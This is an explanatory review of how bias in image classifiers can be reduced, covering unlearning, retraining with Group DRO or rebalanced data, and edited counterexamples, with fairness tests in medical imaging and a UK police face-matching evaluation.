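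Deleting images until the four groups were the same size would leave 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images, or 4.7%. Requiring only that each kind of bird appear equally often on both backgrounds would leave 2 × 56 + 2 × 184 = 480 images, or 10%. An exact method would then have to remove everything the network learned from the other 90%, including what it learned about birds.

Such drastic deletion can still work when the network has learned useful features from other data. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024), training on groups of equal size raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.9% to 85.5%. Networks for this dataset usually start with bird features learned from ImageNet, and deleting Waterbirds pictures does not remove those features. Deletion would probably do more harm with medical images of a kind that the pretrained network had never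 seen.

Deleting examples can't fix under-representation, and deletion requests could make it worse. Bourtoule and colleagues expect that people from groups that models treat unfairly may be more likely to request deletion, which would leave even fewer examples of those groups.

### When the developer finds only some of the bad data

Mislabelled or manipulated pictures are an easier case because there really is a set of bad examples, but a developer will seldom find all of them. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer has found only some of them.

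In one test, 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures had a small white patch added to the corner and were all given the same label, which created a spurious correlation between the patch and that label. In another, half the cats and half the dogs had their labels swapped. Each unlearning method was then given between 10% and 100% of the altered pictures, and accuracy was measured on new pictures with the patch, or on new cats and dogs.

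| Method | Patch | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch without the known bad pictures | No improvement with less than 80% found | Steady improvement as more were found |
| Further training on the remaining pictures | Poor unless most were found | Better than Scrub |
| Scrub, which also pushes the network away from its old answers on the bad pictures | Somewhat better than further training | Worse than further training |
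| Making answers on the bad pictures random | Poor | Poor |
| Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) | Worked with only 10% found | Failed |

Exact unlearning of the known pictures failed to remove the patch's effect. If a developer finds 350 of the 500 patched pictures, the other 150 are only 0.3% of the dataset but are enough to teach a new network the same rule.

SSD divides each weight's importance for the known bad pictures by its importance for the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. For the patch, a few weights had ratios as high as 800, while for the swapped labels none reached 200. This suggests that the patch rule depended on a few weights and the confusion between cats and dogs depended on many. Even where SSD worked, it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy on pictures without the patch by about nine percentage points, from 90.5%.

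*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) attributes these results to how much the bad examples have in common. An overlooked picture with a random wrong label mostly affects the network's answer to that picture, while one with a patch helps teach a rule that applies to every patched picture.

Their method, REM, adds new units to the network and reduces the influence of the known bad pictures on the original weights. It then trains the enlarged network on all the data, sending the known bad pictures through one fixed set of new units so that these units absorb the unwanted pattern, and discards the new units after training. The researchers averaged the results over three kinds of corruption, with between 10% and 100% of the bad pictures known. The repaired network classified 81% of the corrupted pictures correctly, compared with 54% after retraining without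 the known bad pictures and 35% with no unlearning. Accuracy on clean pictures was about 90% in all three cases.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as deteriorating rapidly when less than 80% of the bad data is known. REM's results suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for planted corruptions. Like a planted corruption, a natural background shortcut is a pattern shared across pictures, so a few leftover pictures could bring it back. But most pictures that support the shortcut have correct labels, and suppressing their influence could also remove what the network learned from them about birds. Neither Goel and colleagues nor Schoepf and colleagues tested this kind of shortcut.

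### Choosing pictures by their effect on the worst group

Even if no single picture is to blame for a shortcut, some may contribute more than others. Data attribution estimates how each training example affects a given prediction. Jain and colleagues used it to decide which pictures to delete, in the method they call D3M. If p is the probability the network gives to the right answer for a test picture z, they approximate

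ln(p/(1 − p)) ≈ τ₁(z) + τ₂(z) + … + τₙ(z)

with one term for each of the n training pictures. A positive τ means that the training picture helps the network classify z, and a negative one means that it hurts. Measuring this directly would mean training many networks on different subsets of the data for every estimate. Jain and colleagues instead use an existing method, TRAK, which estimates the terms by comparing the directions in which different pictures would move the weights. They average its results over 100 networks, each of which learned from half the data.

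For every training picture, D3M averages the effect on each group in a validation set with group labels. It then gives more weight to groups with a high loss:

score = [e^(loss of A) × effect on A + e^(loss of B) × effect on B + …] ÷ [e^(loss of A) + e^(loss of B) + …]

Suppose a picture has an average effect of +0.02 on group A, whose loss is 0.1, and −0.03 on group B, whose loss is 1.5. Its score is (1.11 × 0.02 − 4.48 × 0.03) ÷ 5.59, or about −0.02. D3M deletes every picture with a negative score and trains a new network. Attribution therefore provides the missing list of pictures to delete, but D3M still relies on retraining to forget them. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

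| Dataset | Ordinary training | Groups equalised by deletion | D3M | D3M without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

The version of D3M that works without group labels looks for test pictures whose predictions depend on an unusual set of training pictures, and treats them as a group. On the age task, equalising the groups meant deleting 30,000 of the 50,000 pictures, while D3M needed to delete only about 10,000. This is good evidence that a minority of the pictures causes much of the harm.

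The formula assumes that the effects of deletions simply add up. A shortcut depends on many pictures together, so the last few hundred deletions may matter more than the first few hundred. Jain and colleagues found that deleting every picture with a negative score removed slightly too many on the age task, and that searching for the best number to delete could improve the result.

### Unlearning applied directly to bias

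In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal tried to remove biases from trained ResNet-18 networks. In CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, they targeted birds photographed from a distance. In CIFAR-10, they put a red square on half the bird pictures and then tried to make the network forget them. In CelebA, they targeted the link between gender and smiling.

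The reported improvements of up to 94.86%, 30.28% and 97.37% on the three datasets are relative reductions in the demographic parity gap. This gap is the difference between groups in how often the network gives a particular answer, right or wrong. For example, a gap that shrinks from 20 percentage points to one has fallen by 95%.

| Dataset and method | Test accuracy | Change in parity gap |
|---|---|---|
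| CUB-200, original network | 78.7% | – |
| CUB-200, retraining without the distant birds | 63.0% | −94.5% |
| CUB-200, best approximate method | 65.1% | −94.9% |
| CIFAR-10, original network | 85.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10, retraining without the marked birds | 75.7% | −83.3% |
| CIFAR-10, best approximate method | 79.0% | −30.3% |
| CelebA, original network | 94.2% | – |
| CelebA, retraining without the forgotten faces | 92.3% | +29.6% |
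| CelebA, best approximate method (gradient ascent) | 50.9% | −97.4% |

The paper's abstract calls the loss of accuracy minimal, but accuracy fell by between 6.5 and 43 percentage points in the three headline results. On CelebA, gradient ascent reduced the network's accuracy at detecting smiles to about chance. Random predictions favour neither men nor women, so the parity gap almost disappears. The paper's combined score still ranks this network first on CelebA, partly because it gives accuracy and fairness only a quarter as much weight as forgetting, privacy or speed.

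Low accuracy on the forgotten pictures also counts as a success in the study. After retraining without the distant birds, the network recognised only 17.7% of them, down from 80.7%, while its accuracy on the other birds fell from 81.3% to 72.3%. The gap between the two groups grew from less than one percentage point to nearly 55. That may be acceptable after a request for erasure, but a developer repairing a bird classifier needs it to recognise distant birds too. Deleting those pictures removed a suspected shortcut but left distant birds under-represented in the training data.

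### Better results with wrong labels

Forgetting works better when the problem is wrong labels. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) compared five approximate methods on Food-101N, a dataset of 310,009 food photographs from the web, about 20% of them mislabelled. They used the list of suspected errors that comes with the dataset.

| Method | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 71.3% | – |
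| Retraining from scratch without the suspected errors | 74.2% | 422 minutes |
| Further training without the suspected errors | 72.8% | 36 minutes |
| Further training with random labels on the suspected errors | 73.1% | 41 minutes |
| Gradient ascent | 71.2% | 9 minutes |

Random labels gave about 60% of the gain from retraining in a tenth of the time, though each figure comes from a single run. In other tests, with random errors in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy rose steadily as the share of errors that were known increased from 25% to 100%. There was no threshold like the one for the patch, which fits Schoepf and colleagues' explanation. But de Santana and Cordeiro measured only overall accuracy, not whether any particular group benefited.

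Most datasets don't come with a list of errors. A network that has memorised a wrong label also has a low loss on that picture, so the loss no longer reveals the error. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at which weights training on a picture would change, ignoring the size of the change. If a cat is labelled "dog", this pattern fits neither class well, but it fits the cats when the label is switched to "cat". The method flags a picture when another label gives a better fit.

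On networks that had memorised their wrong labels, the method found 31% to 72% of the errors, and 94% to 98% of the pictures it flagged were mislabelled. Retraining without the flagged pictures raised accuracy by an average of 11.5 percentage points over 22 tests. The method was weaker when people had confused similar classes. On one dataset with human labels, it found 28% of the mistakes between related classes and 54% of the others. The errors it misses are therefore often systematic, such as confusion between two similar reptiles, which a network can learn as a pattern.

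### How to check that a bias is gone

Inspecting a network's weights can't prove that it has forgotten an example. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that networks trained on the same data can have different weights, and that networks trained on different data can have the same weights. For exact unlearning, the evidence that the examples had no influence on the final network is the training procedure itself. Even then, the network may have learned the same bias from other examples.

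Researchers often test approximate unlearning with a membership inference attack, which measures privacy: a second model tries to tell whether a picture was in the training data. In Aylapuram and colleagues' CelebA experiment, one method reduced the attack to about chance, with an AUC of 0.47, even though the parity gap grew by 12%.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, give another reason to measure each group separately. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which 99.5% of the backgrounds matched the bird, then tried to make it forget one of the two classes. During gradient ascent, the network got better at recognising birds of that class on the unusual background, apparently because it stopped relying on the background before it lost the ability to recognise the birds. On balanced test pictures, the final network recognised the supposedly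 forgotten class 45% of the time on one background and 2% on the other, for an average of 23.5%.

Kwon and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify the background from the network's embeddings, and the classifier became much less accurate after unlearning. This supports their explanation, but a linear classifier can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, so this test would not be enough to certify that the bias has been removed.

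A stronger check would compare every group's accuracy on balanced pictures before and after unlearning. This would reveal both the collapse on CelebA and the loss of the distant birds. The developer could then repeat the test that moves the same birds between backgrounds. Even an unbiased network will change some answers when the background changes, so the developer needs a reference for comparison, ideally several networks trained on data without the correlation. But a developer who could train those networks on the full task could deploy one of them instead, so this comparison is most useful for testing an unlearning method on a smaller dataset first.

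## Does retraining on corrected data remove the bias?

Unlearning can only remove what a network learned from particular pictures, whereas retraining on a corrected dataset can also add missing examples, such as waterbirds on land. In tests, retraining usually works well against a spurious correlation that the developer has identified. It works less well against cues that nobody labelled, or when the network is used somewhere unlike the place where the data was collected.

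### Ways to correct a dataset

| Correction | What it changes | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting missing cases | Adds real pictures of small groups | Access to such cases, permission to use them, and correct labels |
| Relabelling | Replaces wrong answers | A way to find likely errors, and people who know the right answers |
| Reweighting | Makes small groups count for more in the loss | Group labels, and some pictures of every group |
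| Subsampling | Discards pictures of large groups | Group labels, and enough pictures left over |
| Generating counterexamples | Adds artificial pictures that go against the correlation | A description of the bias, and a good image generator or editor |

Under-representation usually calls for new pictures. Counting one blond man 50 times does not show the network a second blond man.

New pictures can also introduce a new shortcut. Suppose a developer adds pictures of blond men from a website that stores small photographs. Saleknia and Sabokrou showed that networks can detect traces of a picture's original resolution after resizing, so the new network could learn to associate those traces with blond hair. Collecting pictures of all four groups from the new website would avoid this.

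### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test a training method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pictures. Group DRO instead chooses the weights θ that minimise

max[L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …, Lₘ(θ)]

where each L is the average loss on the training pictures of one group. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.05 on each of the two large Waterbirds groups, 0.6 on landbirds on water and 0.9 on waterbirds on land. Its average loss is only 0.08. Another network has a loss of 0.2 on every group. Ordinary training prefers the network with the lower average, while Group DRO prefers the one whose worst loss is 0.2 instead of 0.9.

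The training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so the group's pictures have more influence on the next training step.

Group DRO fails if the network memorises its training pictures, because every group's loss is then close to zero and there is little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent a perfect fit, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new pictures.

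| Training | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits every picture | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Comparing the two methods within a row exaggerates the benefit, because ordinary training does worse under the restrictions that help Group DRO. Comparing each method's best result is fairer. Ordinary training reaches 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, while Group DRO reaches 86.0% and 88.3%. Group DRO's average accuracy, however, is lower by about four points on Waterbirds and three on CelebA.

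Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, the drop was 15.4 points for waterbirds on land and 1.0 for landbirds on land. A refined version of Group DRO accounts for this by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. The added term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

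### Is simple rebalancing as good?

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared Group DRO with simpler corrections on two image datasets and two text datasets. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
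| Reweighting groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO was clearly better only on the sentence pairs. On the pictures, the differences between the three corrections were no larger than the variation between runs. Subsampling also took 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39, because it discards so much. On CelebA, it keeps 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 faces, or 3.4% of the training set.

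Discarding data, even 97% of it, can help. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) analyses this effect for a linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. A large group usually contains more extreme examples than a small one. If extreme examples are common enough, those in the large group push the boundary towards the small group. Making the groups equal in size removes this imbalance.

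Reweighting keeps all the data, but in a simulation by Idrissi and colleagues, it worked well only if training stopped at the right moment. Otherwise the network memorised the exceptions, as it does under Group DRO.

Ordinary training scored 85.5% on Waterbirds in Idrissi and colleagues' experiment, compared with 60.0% in the earlier one. A likely reason is that they used group labels in a validation set to choose each method's settings and stopping point. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ordinary training, 14.9 for Group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. A developer who has only a few group labels should therefore use them in the validation set.

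Later results also favour simple methods. Deep Feature Reweighting matched or beat these scores on both image datasets while retraining only the last layer. On coloured digits, *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) found that rebalancing helped more when the bias was stronger. Rankings may not carry over to other data, though, as the comparison of Waterbirds with NICO++ showed.

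### Editing pictures to create counterexamples

Rebalancing needs at least a few pictures that go against the correlation. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) creates such pictures by editing those that fit the correlation.

Their program uses a vision-language model to list keywords for every training picture, such as "woman" or "water". For each class, it considers only keywords that make the class more likely, then picks the one with the highest mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the keyword applies reduces uncertainty about the class. This keeps the program from picking rare keywords. In a set of 100 waterbirds and 100 landbirds, suppose "water" describes 95 of the waterbird pictures and five of the landbird pictures, while "snow" describes a single waterbird picture. "Snow" appears only with a waterbird, but its mutual information is just 0.005 bits,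 compared with 0.71 for "water".

An image-editing model then makes two new versions of each picture. One changes the cue but keeps the class, for example by turning a young woman into a young man. The other changes the class but keeps the cue, by turning her into an old woman. The developer adds both versions to the original data and trains a new classifier in the ordinary way.

Seo and colleagues tested this on datasets in which every training picture fitted the correlation. The networks trained on photographs started from random weights, so their Waterbirds scores are not comparable with those of pretrained networks.

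| Dataset | Against the correlation, ordinary | Against, BiasEdit | With the correlation, ordinary | With, BiasEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.6% | 91.3% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Young and old faces (cue: gender) | 38.0% | 62.5% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Cats and dogs (cue: fur brightness) | 20.0% | 59.0% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Waterbirds | 21.7% | 58.3% | 95.1% | 91.5% |

These are large gains, but gaps of 33 to 38 percentage points remain on the three sets of photographs. The gains do not come mainly from more data. Training on a random sample of the edited dataset, no larger than the original, gave an average accuracy of 74.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 74.9% for the full edited set. Training on new pictures generated from written descriptions gave only 62.0%, apparently because those pictures differed from the originals in pose, camera angle and other details.

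BiasEdit uses outside knowledge to tell the core feature from the spurious one, because biased data alone is not enough to do this. The program excludes keywords that name the class, and the editing model has already learned what waterbirds and forests look like. Collapsed lungs would be a harder test, because an editing model that had learned to associate them with chest drains might add a drain whenever it added the disease.

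### Correcting ImageNet's "person" categories

Sometimes the categories themselves need correcting. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reviewed the 2,832 categories of people in the full version of ImageNet. ImageNet's makers had taken its categories from WordNet, an older database of English words, and missed some slurs when they removed offensive terms.

| Stage | Categories left | Pictures left |
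|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Without unsafe categories | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Without categories that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

Twelve graduate students flagged 1,593 categories as unsafe, either because the label was offensive or because applying it to a stranger could be, as with labels for religion. Online workers then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how easily each remaining category brought an image to mind. Yang and colleagues recommended training only on categories that scored at least 4, since a photograph can't show, for example, whether someone is a philanthropist. The ratings were imperfect. "Daughter" scored 5, although nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from other women.

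Even the 158 categories had skewed pictures, because search engines return the most distinctive examples. "Mother", for instance, mostly showed women holding children. The researchers had workers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people pictured, but decided for ethical reasons not to publish these labels. They planned a website where users could request pictures with a chosen demographic mix. Withholding the labels protects the people in the photographs, but it also means developers can't use these pictures to measure error rates by group.

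Correcting the dataset doesn't change a network that has already learned from the old version. It would hardly change most new networks either, because developers usually train on a subset of 1,000 categories, and only three of those describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. That subset has other biases, such as a shortage of pictures from poorer countries.

### Bias that survives balanced data

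Balancing a dataset for gender does not balance every feature that correlates with gender. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks to recognise objects in COCO images and actions in imSitu images. They then trained another network, the attacker, to guess a pictured person's gender from a recognition network's predictions alone.

Some of this information comes from the task. If more women than men appear with plates, even a perfect list of objects helps the attacker guess gender. The researchers therefore also gave a second attacker the true labels, with enough random errors added to match the network's accuracy. They called the difference between the two attackers' accuracies "bias amplification".

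| Training data | Pictures | Attacker, true labels with errors | Attacker, network's answers | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

Balancing made gender harder to guess, especially on COCO, but did not reduce the amplification. It also removed 73% of COCO's training pictures, and the network's mean average precision, a measure of how well it finds objects, fell from 58.2 to 48.2.

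Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to cues that nobody labelled. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures. A network could learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole dataset, the network would then predict "cooking" too often for women.

But their measure probably overstates the effect, because one attacker received only yes-or-no labels while the other received the network's exact scores, which carry more information about a picture. Even a network that treated men and women alike might therefore show some amplification.

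*DPA* (2024) tests the explanation more directly, using 288 COCO pictures for each combination of man or woman and sink or no sink. When a one-pixel cue was planted in these pictures, a network learned to associate men with sinks. An unlabelled cue can therefore bias a network even when the labelled features are perfectly balanced, but an experiment with a planted cue can't measure how often this happens naturally.

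Wang and colleagues proposed penalising the network during training for internal responses that revealed gender. This cut amplification by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points, a much smaller drop than balancing caused.

### Fairness at a new hospital

A network that is fair at the hospital that supplied its training data can be unfair at another hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens. Their preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), describes 3,456 convolutional networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston. The methods included ordinary training, resampling, Group DRO and DANN, which discourages embeddings that reveal a patient's group.

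The corrections worked on new X-rays from Boston. For an ordinary network trained to detect enlarged hearts, the share of cases missed differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and DANN could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC. However, among networks trained to detect X-rays with no disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease.

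The researchers then tested the networks on five collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but those that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. The researchers compared the fairness gaps in Boston with those elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. The correlation was negative in five and only weakly positive in three. In those eight cases, choosing the fairest network in Boston would have done little for fairness elsewhere or made it worse.

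This can happen even if a network gets worse for everyone. One ordinary network, trained on X-rays from California, was almost equally likely to miss disease in men and women there. In Boston its miss rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a better way to choose a network using only the original hospital's data. Choosing the network whose embeddings contained the least information about patients' groups led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. DANN, which directly trains a network to remove this information, did best on average. The evidence is weaker than its p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ implies. The test covered 42 combinations of collection, diagnosis and characteristic, too few to produce a p-value that small, so it probably treated 1,000 random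 resamples of them as independent observations.

More varied training data may help too. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that some models' specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, fell by up to 24% on data from outside hospitals. Training on data from several hospitals improved the results. Adding artificial images also helped, raising one model's AUC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933.

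### A repair to seven pathology models

A supplier could also make a network less sensitive to laboratories' different dyes and scanners before anyone reuses it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness* (November 2026) describes doing this to seven pathology models. These are large networks pretrained on microscope images of tissue, which other developers adapt to tasks such as classifying tumours. Their embeddings reflect the dye and scanner used as well as the tissue.

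The repair, called SPECTRA, uses a public dataset that shows the same tissue samples under 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. At each step, the training program picks two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 places in the tissue. For each place, the network must match its image under one combination to the image of the same place among all 900 under the other. Without some extra weighting for similar tissue, the loss is

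loss = −ln(e^(s/0.07) ÷ [e^(s₁/0.07) + e^(s₂/0.07) + … + e^(s₉₀₀/0.07)])

where s₁ to s₉₀₀ measure how similar each candidate's embedding is to the original's, and s is the value for the correct match. Suppose s is 0.9. If the other 899 candidates have a similarity of 0.5, the correct match gets a probability of 25%. If training lowers their similarity to 0.3, the probability rises to 85%. All 900 candidates share the same stain and scanner, so only the tissue can identify the right one.

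The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained small added components, equivalent to less than 5% of each model's weights. They then measured robustness by looking at the images with the most similar embeddings:

robustness = A ÷ (A + B)

Here A counts neighbours that show the same kind of tissue from a different hospital, and B counts neighbours that show a different kind from the same hospital. The scores rose from a range of 0.47–0.86 to a range of 0.84–0.91. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same test to decide when to stop training. A separate set of 38 classification tasks provides better evidence. On those tasks, the average AUC rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038.

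Calibration, however, deteriorated in four models, and in three of them by more than the variation between runs. On one task that used images from the Cancer Genome Atlas, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points. In that collection, each code for the source of a sample belongs to one hospital and one cancer type, so a model can use signs of the hospital to identify the cancer. Scores may have fallen because the models stopped using this shortcut or because they lost useful information about tissue. The experiments did not distinguish between these explanations or measure diagnostic accuracy in patients.

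SPECTRA did not need the models' original training images, many of which are proprietary. However, existing products will not benefit until their developers adopt the new version, and each developer will probably need to refit its own last layer because the embeddings have changed.

### When equality makes everyone worse off

A smaller gap between groups does not mean that the disadvantaged group is better off. Suppose a network makes errors on 5% of one group and 15% of another, and retraining changes these figures to 18% and 20%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to two, but both groups get worse results. Philosophers and lawyers call it levelling down when equality is achieved by making the better-off group worse off, but in this example the worse-off group loses too.

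In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) tested existing fairness methods on 13 facial attributes in CelebA. Every method lowered average accuracy for both men and women.

One explanation divides a group's error into three parts: noise in the labels, the network's inability to fit the data, and the extra mistakes it makes on new pictures. A large network can fit its training pictures almost perfectly, so nearly all of the gap between groups comes from the extra mistakes, and a fairness penalty calculated on the training pictures has almost nothing to correct. The penalty can still disturb training and cause more mistakes in both groups. This may shrink the gap, because a classifier that answers at random is wrong equally often in both groups.

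*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes another cause: requiring equality between groups while otherwise maximising accuracy. Suppose a model detects 90% of a disease in one group and 70% in another. Raising the lower figure may cause many more false alarms, while lowering the higher one may reduce overall accuracy less. Training a model only to equalise the rates and keep accuracy high could therefore make it miss more disease in the first group.

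Group DRO avoids this incentive because making a better-served group worse does not improve its objective. Zietlow and colleagues likewise recommend judging a network by its performance on the worst group and collecting more data for that group. To test the idea on a fixed dataset, they generated artificial faces by blending real ones that shared an attribute. With groups defined by gender and attribute, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, averaged over 32 attributes, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

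Levelling down also occurs in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads to reduce differences in who sees them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the settlement's measures but raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) addresses this by scoring each method on both the gap between groups and the harm it does to performance.

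### What can prevent retraining

A developer may no longer have the training data, or may never have had the right to use them for a new product. ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial use, and researchers must sign an agreement to get the Boston X-rays. A company that downloaded a pretrained model often can't find out what data the model was trained on.

Missing group labels are another obstacle. Only two of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used recorded patients' race, so they could check racial fairness at just one outside site.

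Retraining also takes more than one run. For each method and dataset, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings five times each, for 250 runs. That is manageable for a ResNet-50 trained on 4,795 bird images, but a company with a very large model may not be able to afford even one full run. Small added components like SPECTRA's cost less, but the developer still has to evaluate the result.

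The retrained network is a new model and can have new weaknesses. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) measured how often an audit's headline figure did not show a decline in performance. The rate was 69.9% across all the fairness methods tested, and 55.0% even between pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point. Retraining alone can therefore make results worse for some people.

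A model also needs a new audit when its patient population changes, even if the model stays the same. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of a system that moves from a children's hospital to a general one. The new hospital will probably have no expert labels for its own images. These labels are expensive, so the hospital should budget for them before it adopts the corrected model.

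## What can a customer do who cannot retrain the model?

A police force or clinic that rents a model, or buys it as finished software, usually has neither the training data nor access to the weights. It can still require a higher score before acting on the output, set a different threshold for each group, have people check the results, block certain answers or switch to another product. British police have tried several of these measures since they learned in 2024 that their face-matching software made more mistakes with some groups than with others.

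### How a threshold trades one error for another

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone. Officers with a picture of an unknown suspect can search these photographs using software from Cognitec. The software scores how similar two faces are and returns the photographs that score above a threshold. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of this software.

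The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, carried out the test for the Home Office, the interior ministry, and reported it in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It recruited 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76 from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. It then searched for their faces among about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each gender in each of three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the same person. In 3,914 it did not, so any result above the threshold was a false match.

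The table converts the results into searches for 1,000 people who are in the database and 1,000 who are not.

| Threshold | Missed matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 avoids 25 false matches but adds 16 missed matches. Raising it further to 0.90 avoids only two more false matches and adds another 55 missed matches.

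The errors were far from equal across groups:

| Person in the picture | False matches at 0.70 | False matches at 0.80 | False matches at 0.90 | Missed matches at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 17.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
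| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

At 0.90 the gap in false matches disappears, but the software then misses 13.1% of Black people, 8.7% of white people and 2.1% of Asian people. A high threshold therefore protects innocent people in every group, but makes the software worse at finding people in some groups than in others. ID Tech reports a similar pattern in the laboratory's earlier test of NEC's NeoFace, another police system. It produced no false matches at a threshold of 0.64, but at 0.58 and below it produced significantly more for Black people.

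The harm from a false match falls on someone in the database, who may become a suspect. Suppose police search for 1,000 people, 100 of whom are in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, the software finds 99 of those 100 and returns a false match for about 24 of the other 900, so about one match in five is wrong. If all 1,000 were Black women, there would be about 89 false matches, and nearly half the matches would be wrong.

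### How far the test can be trusted

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This ratio, 9.9% to 0.1% at a setting of 0.80, is imprecise because the test included 82 white women and probably about 800 searches for them, so 0.1% is about one false match. The ratio falls to about five at 0.70, although the gap in percentage points is much wider there. The bias itself is not in doubt, since the laboratory found the difference between Black women and Black men at 0.80 statistically significant (p < 0.001).

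The real database is also about 100 times as large as the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. If a search of 180,000 photographs has a 0.1% chance of a false match, a search of 19 million similar photographs would have a chance of about 10%, assuming the comparisons are independent. A threshold that produced no false matches in the test might therefore produce some in practice.

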